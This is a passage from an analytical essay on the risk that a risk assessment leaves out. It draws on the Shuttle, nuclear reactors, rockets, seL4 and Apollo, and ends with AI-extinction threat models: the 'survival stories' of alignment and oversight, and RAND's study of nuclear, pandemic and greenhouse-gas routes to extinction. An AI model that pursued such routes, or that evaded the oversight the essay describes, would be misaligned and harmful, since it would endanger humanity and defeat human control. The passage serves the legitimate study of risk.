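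For the Shuttle, they started from NASA's retrospective model, which put the risk on the first flight at about 1 in 12. They then estimated what a careful analyst would have calculated without knowing about the accidents, by replacing the probabilities of booster failure and debris damage with the much lower values for the improved Shuttle of later years. This lowered the figure to about 1 in 42. They estimated that the actual risk on Challenger's last flight was about five times what such an analyst would have calculated. Before the 87th flight, it was still about three times as high.

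These ratios depend on a guess about what the hypothetical careful analyst would have believed. Real estimates in the early 1980s ranged from about 1 in 35 to 1 in 100,000, so choosing a different one would change the ratios enormously.

Benjamin and colleagues also examined rockets, most of which had never had a probabilistic risk assessment. They compared early failures with later ones, assuming that failure rates fell mostly because engineers found and fixed unexpected problems. Among launch systems that first flew between 1957 and 1999, 21 of the 75 launches they counted from the first five flights failed (28%), compared with about 7% of all launches.

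The ratio differed widely between programmes. The Soviet Union developed its Molniya and Soyuz rockets under extreme time pressure, and their initial risk was about ten times the risk from known sources. The ratio was about three for the American Atlas and about one for the Delta. Engineers had developed the Delta from an earlier rocket, the Thor, by replacing the parts that had proved unreliable, so most of the unexpected problems had already appeared in the Thor.

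They turned this evidence into recommended margins. Each margin is a multiple of the calculated risk, and the analyst adds it to that risk. The last column applies each margin to a system with a calculated risk of 1 in 1,000.

| System | Margin to add, as a multiple of calculated risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, with the risk no longer falling | 0 | 1 in 1,000 |
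| New system, familiar technology, little time pressure, safety ahead of cost | About 1 | 1 in 500 |
| New technology under time pressure, but safety ahead of cost and schedule | About 2 | 1 in 333 |
| New technology under time pressure, with cost or schedule at least as important as safety | About 4 | 1 in 200 |
| New technology under extreme time pressure, with safety a much lower priority and a highly hierarchical management | Up to 9 | Up to 1 in 100 |

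They consider a margin of about four typical for complex systems with little or no operating experience. On that basis, the routes to failure and the errors that a calculation misses usually add more risk than everything it includes, but rarely more than ten times as much.

The figures are best treated as rough. Benjamin and colleagues offer the margins as an indication of typical sizes rather than a rule, and most of their data comes from space programmes. Engineers expect new rockets to have some early problems, and without an original risk assessment nobody can say exactly which early failures were surprises.

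The margins also apply only to full assessments. Benjamin and colleagues exclude limited ones that knowingly leave out important sources of risk. A report on three or four scenarios is far more limited than the assessments behind the table, so an analyst can't multiply its total by five and treat the result as an upper bound.

Expressing the margin as a multiple of the known risk also implies that reducing the known risk reduces the unknown risk. This is true only of measures that protect against many routes. After the Columbia accident, for example, NASA began inspecting Shuttles in orbit for foam damage, and the inspections could also reveal damage from tiny meteoroids. A repair that addresses only one listed route doesn't reduce the unknown risk, so it should leave the margin unchanged.

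### Nuclear reactors

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated the risk of a core melt at an American plant at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years by the end of 2012 and had three accidents in which a core melted (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima). That is about 1 in 5,000 per reactor-year, or four times the predicted rate.

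Three accidents are too few to establish that the true rate was four times the prediction. If the true rate had been 1 in 20,000, the expected number of accidents would have been about 0.75, and the chance of three or more would have been about 4%. The prediction therefore looks too low, but chance might explain part of the difference. The count also treats Fukushima, where three reactors melted, as one accident. Counting each melted core separately would give a rate of about 1 in 3,000, but one tsunami caused all three Fukushima melts, so they are hardly independent evidence.

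A fair comparison is also difficult because the study was about American plants, and Chernobyl was a Soviet reactor of a very different design. An analysis of one kind of reactor isn't incomplete merely because it leaves out accidents that only another kind can have.

Benjamin and colleagues also suggest that the true risk in 1975 may have been ten times the prediction, since Three Mile Island and Chernobyl both occurred within the first 4,000 reactor-years. This is weaker evidence than the factor of four, because ending the count soon after an accident makes the rate look higher than fixing the period beforehand would.

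The causes of the accidents show more about what the study missed. Benjamin and colleagues attribute only Fukushima to a known risk. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators misdiagnosed the problem, partly because the control room gave them poor information, and their actions made it worse. The study had considered ways a reactor might lose its emergency cooling water, but not this one. Chernobyl began with operators doing things that analyses of the time didn't cover. If we count only Fukushima against the listed routes, their observed rate is about 1 in 15,000, close to the prediction.

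In their review, the Lewis group's members disagreed over how much unlisted sequences could add to the risk. Three Mile Island happened about six months after the review came out. Both sides were arguably right, because something did turn up, but a factor of four is fairly small.

The group had been firmer in its view that the study's margins of error were too narrow. Slovic and colleagues point out that the study had set them using a procedure known to make people overconfident. In experiments, when people give a range that they are 98% sure contains the true value, the value falls outside it 20 to 50% of the time. Seven internationally known engineers did no better when they estimated how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it gave way. Each gave a range that should have had a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the seven ranges contained it.

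### What engineers tend to miss

The omissions in these records follow a pattern. Fault trees are good at tracing how one broken part affects the parts it is meant to work with, but much worse at showing how unrelated parts can interact or how people will behave.

Slovic and colleagues collected several examples. The designers of the DC-10 airliner hadn't realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant, the cables for several safety systems ran close together, so a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems. Dams and levees made floods rarer but encouraged people to build on the flood plain, and the average yearly loss rose.

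External changes can add routes to failure after analysts finish a list, so a list that was complete can be badly out of date a year later. Benjamin and colleagues describe how a government directive led NASA to stop using Freon to apply the Shuttle's foam. More debris then hit the vehicle, and the total risk rose by about 80%.

### Software threat models

Software engineers face the same problem when they draw up threat models, which describe who might attack a system and how. *A Descriptive Study of Microsoft's Threat Modeling Technique*, by Riccardo Scandariato, Kim Wuyts and Wouter Joosen, measured how much such models miss. The researchers asked computer science students to apply STRIDE, a method in which analysts check each part of a system diagram for six kinds of threat, such as tampering with data or impersonating a user. Most of the threats the students reported were genuine, but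 the students overlooked roughly two thirds of the threats on a reference list.

A manager who checked the students' reports would have found mostly sound work and no sign of how much was missing. People who judge a threat model by the quality of its entries can easily overlook omissions in the same way.

Professionals might well do better than students, as the mechanics did with the fault tree. People also compiled the reference list, so it may have had gaps, in which case the students missed an even larger share. Two thirds of the threats aren't necessarily two thirds of the risk, because the students may have found the worst ones first. That is less reassuring against a skilled attacker, who can switch to a minor route when a defender blocks the serious ones.

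### Apollo and the opposite mistake

The Moon landings show that a numerical analysis can also make a project look far too dangerous. In the 1960s, NASA hired General Electric to calculate the chance of landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely. Haggai Cohen, a former deputy chief engineer at NASA, told IEEE Spectrum that the calculated chance was less than 5%. The head of NASA feared that publishing the figure would do irreparable harm, and he ended the work.

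Six of the seven crews that set out to land on the Moon did so, and all seven came home. If each mission had had a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least six successes would have been about one in 10 million. The 5% estimate is hard to reconcile with that record, though it might have been closer to the truth for the early design it examined, since engineers went on improving the spacecraft.

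Small errors in estimating the reliability of many parts could produce such a figure. A mission that needs 1,000 parts to work has a 5% chance of success if each part has an independent 99.7% chance of working, and a 90% chance if each part is 99.99% reliable. Analysts with little data on new parts could easily confuse these two levels of reliability.

Such a calculation also leaves out unplanned rescues. When an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13 in 1970, the crew survived by using the lunar lander as a lifeboat. A list of failures that omits ways to recover makes the risk look too large. The Lewis group found the same fault in the Reactor Safety Study, which did not account for operators' ability to improvise.

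The Apollo estimate was far too pessimistic. Cohen said that because of it, NASA "studiously stayed away" from numerical risk assessment and relied on careful design instead. By the time it flew the Shuttle, the agency had not collected much of the data that a good assessment would have needed, which helped lead to a Shuttle estimate that was far too optimistic.

Apollo cost about three times an early estimate, according to Benjamin and colleagues, who found similar overruns in other space programmes. They suggest that the habits behind cost overruns may also lead people to underestimate safety risks. In Apollo's case, though, the cost estimate was too low and the risk estimate was too high.

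### Which analyses people check

These records overrepresent risk analyses that missed something. After a disaster, investigators go back to the original assessment and look for what it left out. When nothing goes wrong, few people have a reason to check, so adequate assessments receive much less attention. The Shuttle and the three reactor accidents are famous because they were failures, and a reader who knows only such cases will overestimate how much lists usually leave out.

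The rocket data suffers less from this problem because it includes systems that did well from the start, such as the Shuttle and the Ukrainian Zenit, neither of which had a failure in its first five launches. But most of these rockets came with no list of routes to failure and no predicted risk, so the data offers few predictions to check. The best-known predictions come from a poor sample.

Selection can also hide omissions. Suppose an analyst calculates a risk of 1 in 10,000 per use when the true figure is 1 in 1,000, because nine tenths of the risk comes from routes that nobody listed. After 100 uses, there is still a 90% chance that nothing has gone wrong, in which case the assessment looks sound. The Shuttle's foam problem stayed hidden in much the same way, since foam could have destroyed a Shuttle from the beginning but did not do so for 22 years. When disasters are very rare, most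 incomplete lists will never be shown to be incomplete.

A fairer test would take every assessment written in a given period, including those for systems that never failed, and compare each prediction with what happened. Pooling the results would help even if each system had run for only a few years. If 1,000 systems each had a predicted risk of 1 in 10,000 per year, we should expect one accident among them in ten years. Five or more would be strong evidence that the assessments had missed something, though it would not show how much any particular one had left out.

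## Ways to put an upper limit on the unlisted risk

Records of past omissions give analysts an average, but someone deciding about a particular system needs an upper limit on that system's unlisted risk. NASA's margins are meant to turn the average into such a limit, but they apply only to full assessments of similar systems. Six other methods don't rely on how much earlier analysts missed. They matter to the dispute over mechanisms because people who demand a mechanism often assume that nobody can say anything definite about a risk without one.

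### Something every route needs

If every route to a harm requires some condition X, the harm can't be more likely than X:

P(harm) ≤ P(X)

Without listing the routes, an analyst can put an upper limit on their total risk by naming a condition, showing that every route requires it, and estimating how likely it is to hold. A nuclear explosion, for example, requires fissile material, in practice plutonium or highly enriched uranium, because ordinary materials can't sustain the chain reaction. Inspectors who account for every kilogram at a plant therefore guard against plots they have never imagined. Default deny, which blocks any program not on an approved list, stops unknown viruses in the same way.

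A condition may be necessary for one harm but not for a similar one. A nuclear bomb requires plutonium or enriched uranium, but a terrorist could contaminate part of a city without either by using a dirty bomb, which spreads other radioactive material, such as the kind used in hospitals, with ordinary explosives.

The hardest part is proving that every route to the harm requires the shared condition. Physics proves this for nuclear explosions. Often, though, the only evidence is that all the known routes require it, and then the argument is no better than the list it was meant to replace. For example, engineers used to assume that outside attackers couldn't reach a computer with no internet connection. But Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010 that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran, probably got into the offline computers there on a USB stick.

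An analyst who isn't sure about "every" can include the doubt in the sum:

P(harm) ≤ P(X) + P(harm by a route that avoids X)

Suppose X has a probability of 0.1%. The analyst estimates a 5% chance that some route avoids X, and a 2% chance that such a route, if it exists, leads to the harm. The second term is then 5% × 2% = 0.1%, which raises the limit from 0.1% to 0.2%.

X can also happen in more than one way. A group that can't make plutonium might steal it, so an analyst who estimates P(X) by listing ways to obtain plutonium is again relying on a short list. Inspectors avoid this by measuring the stock itself, which reveals a loss whatever the method of theft. That doesn't help with a secret plant whose stock they can't measure. The same problem applies to the four capabilities that RAND's 2025 report on extinction lists as necessary for an AI system to cause it.

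### Dividing the possibilities by logic

An analyst can also divide the possible outcomes into categories that cover all of them. Kaplan and Garrick's category N+1 does this, but it puts everything unknown into one category that nobody knows how to estimate. It is more useful to divide the outcomes according to questions that people can investigate.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) tried this in *AI Survival Stories* for the risk that AI destroys humanity, which they define as extinction, near-extinction or a loss of human autonomy within a few thousand years. They start from two claims: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either claim is false.

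The first claim could fail because scientific barriers stop the technology from advancing ("technical plateau") or because humanity bans the research ("cultural plateau"). The second could fail because the systems' goals keep them from destroying humanity ("alignment") or because people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of doing so ("oversight"). Humanity is destroyed only if all four of these survival stories fail:

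P(destruction) = P(technical plateau fails) × P(cultural plateau fails, given that) × P(alignment fails, given both) × P(oversight fails, given all three)

Each factor is conditional on the earlier stories having failed, so the formula allows for dependence between the stories as long as people enter the right figures. The table shows five sets of figures that Cappelen and colleagues tried. The middle columns give each story's chance of success if the earlier ones have failed.

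| Viewpoint | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

They conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". If the two plateaus together have an 80% chance of saving humanity, alignment and oversight must succeed in at least 75% of the remaining cases to keep the risk at or below 5%. They think the strong optimist's figures are inappropriate given the challenges each story faces.

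This approach lists ways to survive instead of routes to disaster, so leaving out an entry makes the estimate of the risk too high rather than too low. The calculation therefore gives an upper limit on the risk without describing how AI would kill anybody.

Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, criticizes the method because its four stories may not cover every way to survive, so it may overestimate the risk. One missing story he describes is a world with many superhuman AI systems, where well-behaved systems might restrain dangerous ones without a plateau or human oversight. He suggests combining the method with the traditional one of describing paths to disaster, which gives a lower limit.

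In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a fifth story and agree that their method gives an upper limit. They doubt that the overestimate is large, and compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons to stay away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. They say it would be odd if the friend stayed away for a reason not on the list. The comparison is less reassuring than it looks, because people have seen guests miss parties many times and know why it happens, but nobody has yet seen a civilisation survive, or fail to survive, the arrival of extremely powerful AI.

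The gaps appear where Cappelen and colleagues divide the good outcomes by cause, because there may be causes they don't list. Their earlier divisions cover every possibility, since AI systems either become extremely powerful or they don't, and if they do, they either destroy humanity or they don't. But a war that destroyed the world's chip factories, for example, could prevent powerful AI without any scientific barrier or ban. Cappelen and colleagues could add "or for any other reason" to each of the two good outcomes, but they would then have to estimate the chance of reasons nobody has thought of.

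The upper limit also fails if humanity can be destroyed even when one of the stories comes true. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that a technical plateau might not be enough to prevent this. AI systems of limited ability could gradually weaken political, economic and military institutions, much as connected banks become more fragile before a financial crisis, until a shock sets off a collapse.

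Cappelen and colleagues reply that if fairly weak systems caused extinction over hundreds of years, this wouldn't count as a technical plateau, because the systems were powerful enough to cause extinction. This definition makes extreme power a necessary condition for destruction. But asking whether AI will plateau then means asking whether it will become powerful enough to destroy humanity in some way or other, which is close to the original question. Engineers can investigate narrower questions, such as whether AI will outperform people at research or planning.

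Grossi (2025) thinks in *What are the odds?* that if someone has no idea how likely each of the four layers is to hold, the relationships between the layers make the risk higher than it first appears. The critics therefore disagree even about whether the estimate is too high or too low. The method has the right logical form for an upper limit, but reasonable-looking inputs produce results that differ by a factor of 6,561.

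### Proof over every case

A mathematical proof covers cases that nobody has tried. For example, every odd number can be written as 2k + 1, where k is a whole number. Its square is 2(2k² + 2k) + 1, so the square of every odd number is also odd. Software engineers can likewise write a precise specification of what a program may do, then prove that the code does nothing else on any input.

One of the best-known examples is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. The paper *seL4* reports a computer-checked proof connecting the kernel's C code to an abstract specification. According to the seL4 project, the proofs rule out whole classes of common errors. One is the buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. The proofs did not require anyone to list the inputs that might cause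 an overflow.

The kernel comes close to what Anderson's panel wanted in 1972, a checkpoint small enough to analyse completely. It has 8,830 lines of C code, according to a presentation by NICTA (2013), the Australian research organisation that developed the kernel.

The proof applies to a model of the computer, so the remaining unlisted routes are wherever the real computer differs from the model. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists those places. For one family of processors, the developers assume that about 340 lines of assembly code and about 1,200 lines of startup code are correct. They also assume that the hardware works as documented and that nobody has tampered with it. The original proof also assumed that the compiler was correct, but for some processors the developers have since removed that assumption by checking the compiled program itself.

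They know that one of the assumptions is false. The proof that secrets don't leak assumes that the model includes every channel information can travel through, but the model leaves out timing. A program may be able to work out a secret from how long an operation takes. In 2018, researchers published two such attacks, Spectre and Meltdown, which between them affected most modern processors. A proof about C code can't rule them out, just as it couldn't have revealed the processor fault that Karger and Schell found on Multics.

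The developers describe their list of assumptions as exhaustive, but for the part of the proof about how the kernel's own use of memory behaves, they write that "you have to trust us that we got all necessary conditions". The completeness of that part therefore depends on people having thought of everything. This is still a great improvement, because specialists know where to look and can examine a page of assumptions much more thoroughly than the thousands of lines of code it replaces.

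A proof's guarantee holds only while users keep its assumptions true. NICTA proved its 2013 result on leaks for a kernel with direct memory access switched off. That feature lets devices such as disks and network cards read and write memory without going through the processor. An owner who turns it on to make the computer faster loses the guarantee.

The specification can also be wrong or incomplete. Engineers might prove that a lift's doors always open when it reaches a floor, but forget to require that they stay shut between floors. Nobody has defined "causes no serious harm to people" as exactly as software engineers can define what it means for one program not to read another's memory. Proof can therefore support a safety argument about a component, but it can't yet settle one about an AI system's effect on the world.

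### Surviving for a long time

The remaining methods need much less knowledge of how a harm would happen. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used how long humanity has survived to estimate the risk that natural causes will wipe it out. Any natural cause of extinction would have ended that record, whether or not anyone knows about it. They chose this method over listing asteroids, supervolcanoes and other hazards because they thought it would be hard to be confident that any list was complete.

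If the yearly rate of extinction is a constant μ, the chance of surviving for t years is

e^(−μt)

Our species has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the extinction rate were 1 in 14,000 per year, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 per year, the chance would be 10%, which makes a lower rate likely but not certain. This is the same reasoning as the 3/n rule for software, with years in place of tests, so a longer record gives a tighter limit.

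| Record | Yearly rate at which survival had a 10% chance | Yearly rate at which survival had a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans, using older fossils, 315,000 years | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| The genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

This limit could be too low, because only survivors can look back. If a thousand species like ours had arisen and 999 had died out, the last would still find an unbroken record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this matters. They assumed that, after modern humans appeared, a further step such as language or science had to occur before anyone could study the past. If that step happens by chance at a constant rate, the limit rises only from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000. The change is small because, if extinction were much more frequent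 than that, the few species that survived long enough to do science would mostly have done so early and would look back on a short history.

The limit does not hold if science always takes nearly 200,000 years to develop, because every observer would then find a long record of survival. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this implausible. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, but such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. They also compared the limits with evidence less affected by this bias. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and the fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years.

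These limits cover only hazards that have stayed the same or declined over the period. They don't apply to nuclear weapons or AI, which didn't exist for almost all of it. Counting only the years since a technology appeared gives a weak limit. By the 10% standard, the 81 years since 1945 only rule out a yearly extinction risk from nuclear weapons of more than about 2.8%. For a technology five years old, the limit is 37%. Even these limits assume a constant risk, whereas a new technology may become much more powerful from one year to the next.

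The old record is still useful when modern conditions make a natural hazard worse. Aeroplanes, for example, can spread a disease that would once have stayed in one valley. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that a yearly chance of extinction from natural disease above 1 in 1,000 would mean modern conditions have raised the risk at least 14-fold. It is reasonable to ask anyone who gives an estimate that high to explain the increase.

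### Searching and finding nothing

How much a failed search proves depends on its power, meaning the chance that it would have found a serious unlisted route if there was one. If p is the probability before the search that such a route exists, and d is the power of the search, Bayes' theorem gives the probability after finding nothing:

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a route exists. If they search with a method that has a 60% chance of finding an existing route, and find nothing, the chance that one exists falls to 29%. With a method that has a 95% chance of finding it, the chance falls to 5%. The result also depends on the starting estimate, so someone who was 90% sure that a route existed should still give it a 31% chance after the stronger search fails.

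To put an upper limit on the unlisted risk, the analyst then has to multiply the chance that an unlisted route exists by the chance that it leads to harm if it does. If the chance of harm is at most 10%, a 5% chance that such a route exists adds at most 0.5 percentage points to the total risk.

Several weak searches can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an unlisted pathway exists, and each search has a 60% chance of finding it if it does. If three independent searches find nothing, the chance that it exists falls to 6%. If the three teams have the same blind spots, the second and third searches add nothing, and the chance falls only to 29%, the same as after one search.

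All of this depends on knowing d, which can't be worked out from the number of experts or the months they spent. One way to measure it is to hide known flaws in a system and count how many the searchers find. If they find 12 out of 20, their estimated power is 60%. Small trials leave a lot of doubt. A team that finds all 20 might still have a power of only 86%, because a team with that power has about a 5% chance of finding them all. To support a claim of 95% with the same confidence, it would have to find 59 out of 59.

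The planted flaws also have to be as hard to find as the real ones. Karger and Schell in effect ran a trial of this kind when they planted a trap door in Honeywell's software. The trap door went unnoticed for about a year.

Researchers can use past failures to test how many pathways a team misses, since they can't plant a new route to a world war for the team to find. They could describe a system as people understood it at some past date, ask the team to list the ways it might fail, and compare the list with what went wrong later. The test works only if the team doesn't already know what went wrong, which rules out famous accidents such as Challenger.

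A third approach is to have two teams search separately, then compare their lists. Suppose team A finds 12 routes, team B finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. Team A found 6 of B's 10, which suggests that it finds about 60% of the routes that exist. If its 12 routes are 60% of the total, there are about 20 routes, of which the two teams together have found 16. Biologists estimate animal populations in much the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

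The estimate assumes that B's routes are a fair sample of all routes. But both teams are likely to find the easy ones, so their lists will overlap heavily and each team will look more thorough than it is. Separately written programs fail on the same inputs for a similar reason. If neither team can imagine a kind of route, comparing their lists won't reveal it. The Good-Turing estimate for fuzzers has the same limitation.

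A search's measured power therefore applies only to a particular kind of route and a particular level of effort. A month-long search by one team is weak evidence that an attacker who looks for two years won't find an unlisted route.

### When the analysis itself is wrong

Each of these methods produces an argument, and arguments can contain mistakes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what this means for very small risks. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the chance if the report's reasoning is sound. Let X be the catastrophe, A a sound argument and ¬A a flawed one. The full probability is

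P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

In their example, the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The second term is then one in a million, so the total is about a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion. If the catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the argument would be a much more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident.

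A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They divide flaws into three kinds: an inadequate theory, an inadequate model and a mistake in the calculation. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb tested in 1954, expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the theory, but their model left out an important contribution from one form of lithium.

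Calculation errors are common even in careful work. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen and colleagues, reports a risk of destruction between roughly 24% and 81% for someone who gives each of its four stories a chance of between 5% and 25%. The lower figure should be 32%, because 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32. The error doesn't affect the paper's conclusion, but one of that size could matter a great deal in an argument that a risk is one in a billion.

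Ord and colleagues applied the formula to particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider started up in New York State, some physicists considered whether it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout space, and the stars have survived them. From this, one group calculated that the risk was below 2 in a billion per year. The calculation took about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the argument had about a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times the calculated limit on the risk.

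After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that its safety case had ignored the survivor problem, which is that people can only ever observe that their own planet is intact. Correcting for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The corrected limit was lower than the original, so a flawed argument can still reach a safe conclusion, but the collider's operators had no way of knowing during those five years that this one had.

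The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva raised similar fears about black holes. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who co-wrote a safety analysis of the machine, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. When an estimate is that small, almost all the risk comes from the chance that the reasoning behind it is wrong. Ord and colleagues calculate that the chance of disaster had to be below about 1.5 in 10 million to keep expected deaths below 1,000. Even if the safety argument had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster if it was flawed would have to be under 0.15%, and they saw no good reason to be confident that it was.

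They still praised the structure of the safety analysis because it didn't rely on one argument. It first gave reasons to think that any black holes would evaporate almost at once. If they didn't evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge, and if charged black holes were dangerous, we would already have seen the damage from those made by cosmic rays. If they lost their charge too, either they would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will last, or cosmic rays would have made similar black holes that destroyed stars astronomers can still see. Each argument matters only if the ones before it fail. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only one in a million.

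Allowing for mistakes nearly always raises a stated risk of one in a billion, because there is almost no room for the true figure to be lower. If the stated risk is 30%, critics might fairly object to the formula on the grounds that a mistake is as likely to have made the risk look too high as too low.

Others might object that the argument forbids everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible mechanism by which dropping a pencil would end the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. In giving this answer, they concede to people like Ng that a bare possibility of error is a reason to avoid an action only if something suggests that the action is more dangerous than the alternative.

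To limit the remainder with the formula, we need a limit on the risk if the argument is flawed, which is usually the number people know least about. If that risk is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total in the original example is two in a billion, and the report was almost right. The same adjustment applies to Ng's hypothetical figure of 1 in 10 million for an AI takeover. A 1% chance that his reasoning is flawed, with a 1% risk if it is, would raise the total to about 1 in 10,000, but nobody has measured either percentage.

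### How much these methods need to know about mechanisms

Survival records and measured searches can put an upper limit on a risk without any account of how the harm would happen. But they require a judgment that the future will resemble the record, or that the unfound routes resemble the planted ones, and making that judgment well takes some knowledge of mechanisms. The formula for flawed arguments doesn't need a mechanism either, but it can only correct a limit that comes from another source.

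Necessary conditions and proofs depend much more on knowledge of mechanisms. An analyst has to understand the physics of a bomb or the workings of a kernel well enough to say what holds on every route. Partitions fall in between, because logic can guarantee that the categories cover everything, but an analyst still has to estimate the probability of each. *AI Survival Stories* makes those estimates by studying how humanity might survive.

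An analyst can therefore put an upper limit on an unlisted risk without knowing its mechanism, as two million years of human survival allow for natural hazards. This is harder for new technologies, which have no long record and which few people have searched for dangers in a way that lets them measure how well the search worked. To set a low limit on the risk from such a technology, an analyst will probably have to find something that all the dangerous routes have in common.

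## The RAND report on extinction from AI and its critics

In May 2025, RAND researchers Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They examined three ways an AI system might wipe out humanity and named four capabilities it would need. If every route to extinction requires those capabilities, the report offers a limit on total risk, which a short list of routes can't provide. Otherwise, it leaves open the risk from routes that don't require them.

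### Could AI succeed?

Vermeer, who proposed the project, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team's hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity." They thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely spread for AI to kill them all with any tools it might have. One convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, so it was falsifiable, as Herley asks security claims to be.

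The hypothesis is weaker than it sounds, because the word "conclusively" means it could be true even if a scenario had a 10% chance of ending in extinction. It also covers only scenarios that people can describe, so it could be true even if a route to extinction exists that nobody has thought of. To reassure a government, an analyst would have to defend a different claim, for example that the total risk this century is below 0.1%. Vermeer's team avoided such figures. Vermeer noted that forecasters often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at between 0 and 10%, and he doubted that these predictions help anyone make policy.

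The team asked whether AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try. For deliberate attempts, the full risk is

P(extinction by a deliberate attempt) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt)

and the team studied only the second factor. That is a sensible way to divide the work, because the physics of a nuclear winter says nothing about what an AI system will want. Studying the question on paper also makes sense. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) points out that nobody should test the extinction hypothesis by experiment unless they are already confident that it is false. Even indirect evidence typically requires building powerful AI, which adds to the risk if there is one.

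### The three routes

The team chose nuclear war, disease and climate change, three threats that people commonly think could end humanity. The table gives the team's conclusions, taken from Vermeer's article and from the passages of the report quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

| Route | Main obstacle | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | People are too numerous and too dispersed | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction |
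| Engineered pandemic | Isolated communities would survive | Unclear whether extinction is likely, but possible |
| Potent greenhouse gases | Somebody would have to make enormous amounts unnoticed | A true extinction threat, but AI's part in it is unclear |

The nuclear finding depends on both safeguards and physical limits. According to ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), the RAND researchers concluded that AI couldn't cause the use of nuclear weapons "at present" because of strict safeguards. They added that this could change if governments brought AI into the chain of decisions or if an AI system gained unauthorised access. Vermeer writes that even if AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and the fallout couldn't cover all usable farmland. A government could remove the safeguards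 with a single decision, but the physical limits will hold unless countries build far more weapons.

Only the physical limit matters for extinction, and other experts seem less sure of it. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) reports on a Lancet study that counts nuclear war among this century's extinction threats, though as an unlikely one.

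Vermeer's main point about disease is that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people. He thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species, and a disease would have to kill 99.99994% of 8 billion people to leave only 5,000. The number of survivors is a crude guide to the chance of recovery, since 800,000 people scattered evenly would come to about 100 in a city of a million, and they might struggle to feed themselves. The team put more weight on communities that would isolate themselves as soon as they saw what was happening, though it did not think these made extinction impossible.

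The team wasn't worried that ordinary climate change would cause extinction, because people could move as far as the poles. But industry can make greenhouse gases much more potent than carbon dioxide, and some last for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the mass of plastic people produce each year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. Whoever did this would have to evade international monitoring while running a vast industrial operation.

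The RAND researchers call this scenario "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis." This is the report's most informative result, especially since sceptics found it. But they also wrote that "it is unclear how AI might be instrumental in causing this effect." People could in principle make these gases without AI. To count the danger as a risk from AI, someone would have to show how much AI raises its probability.

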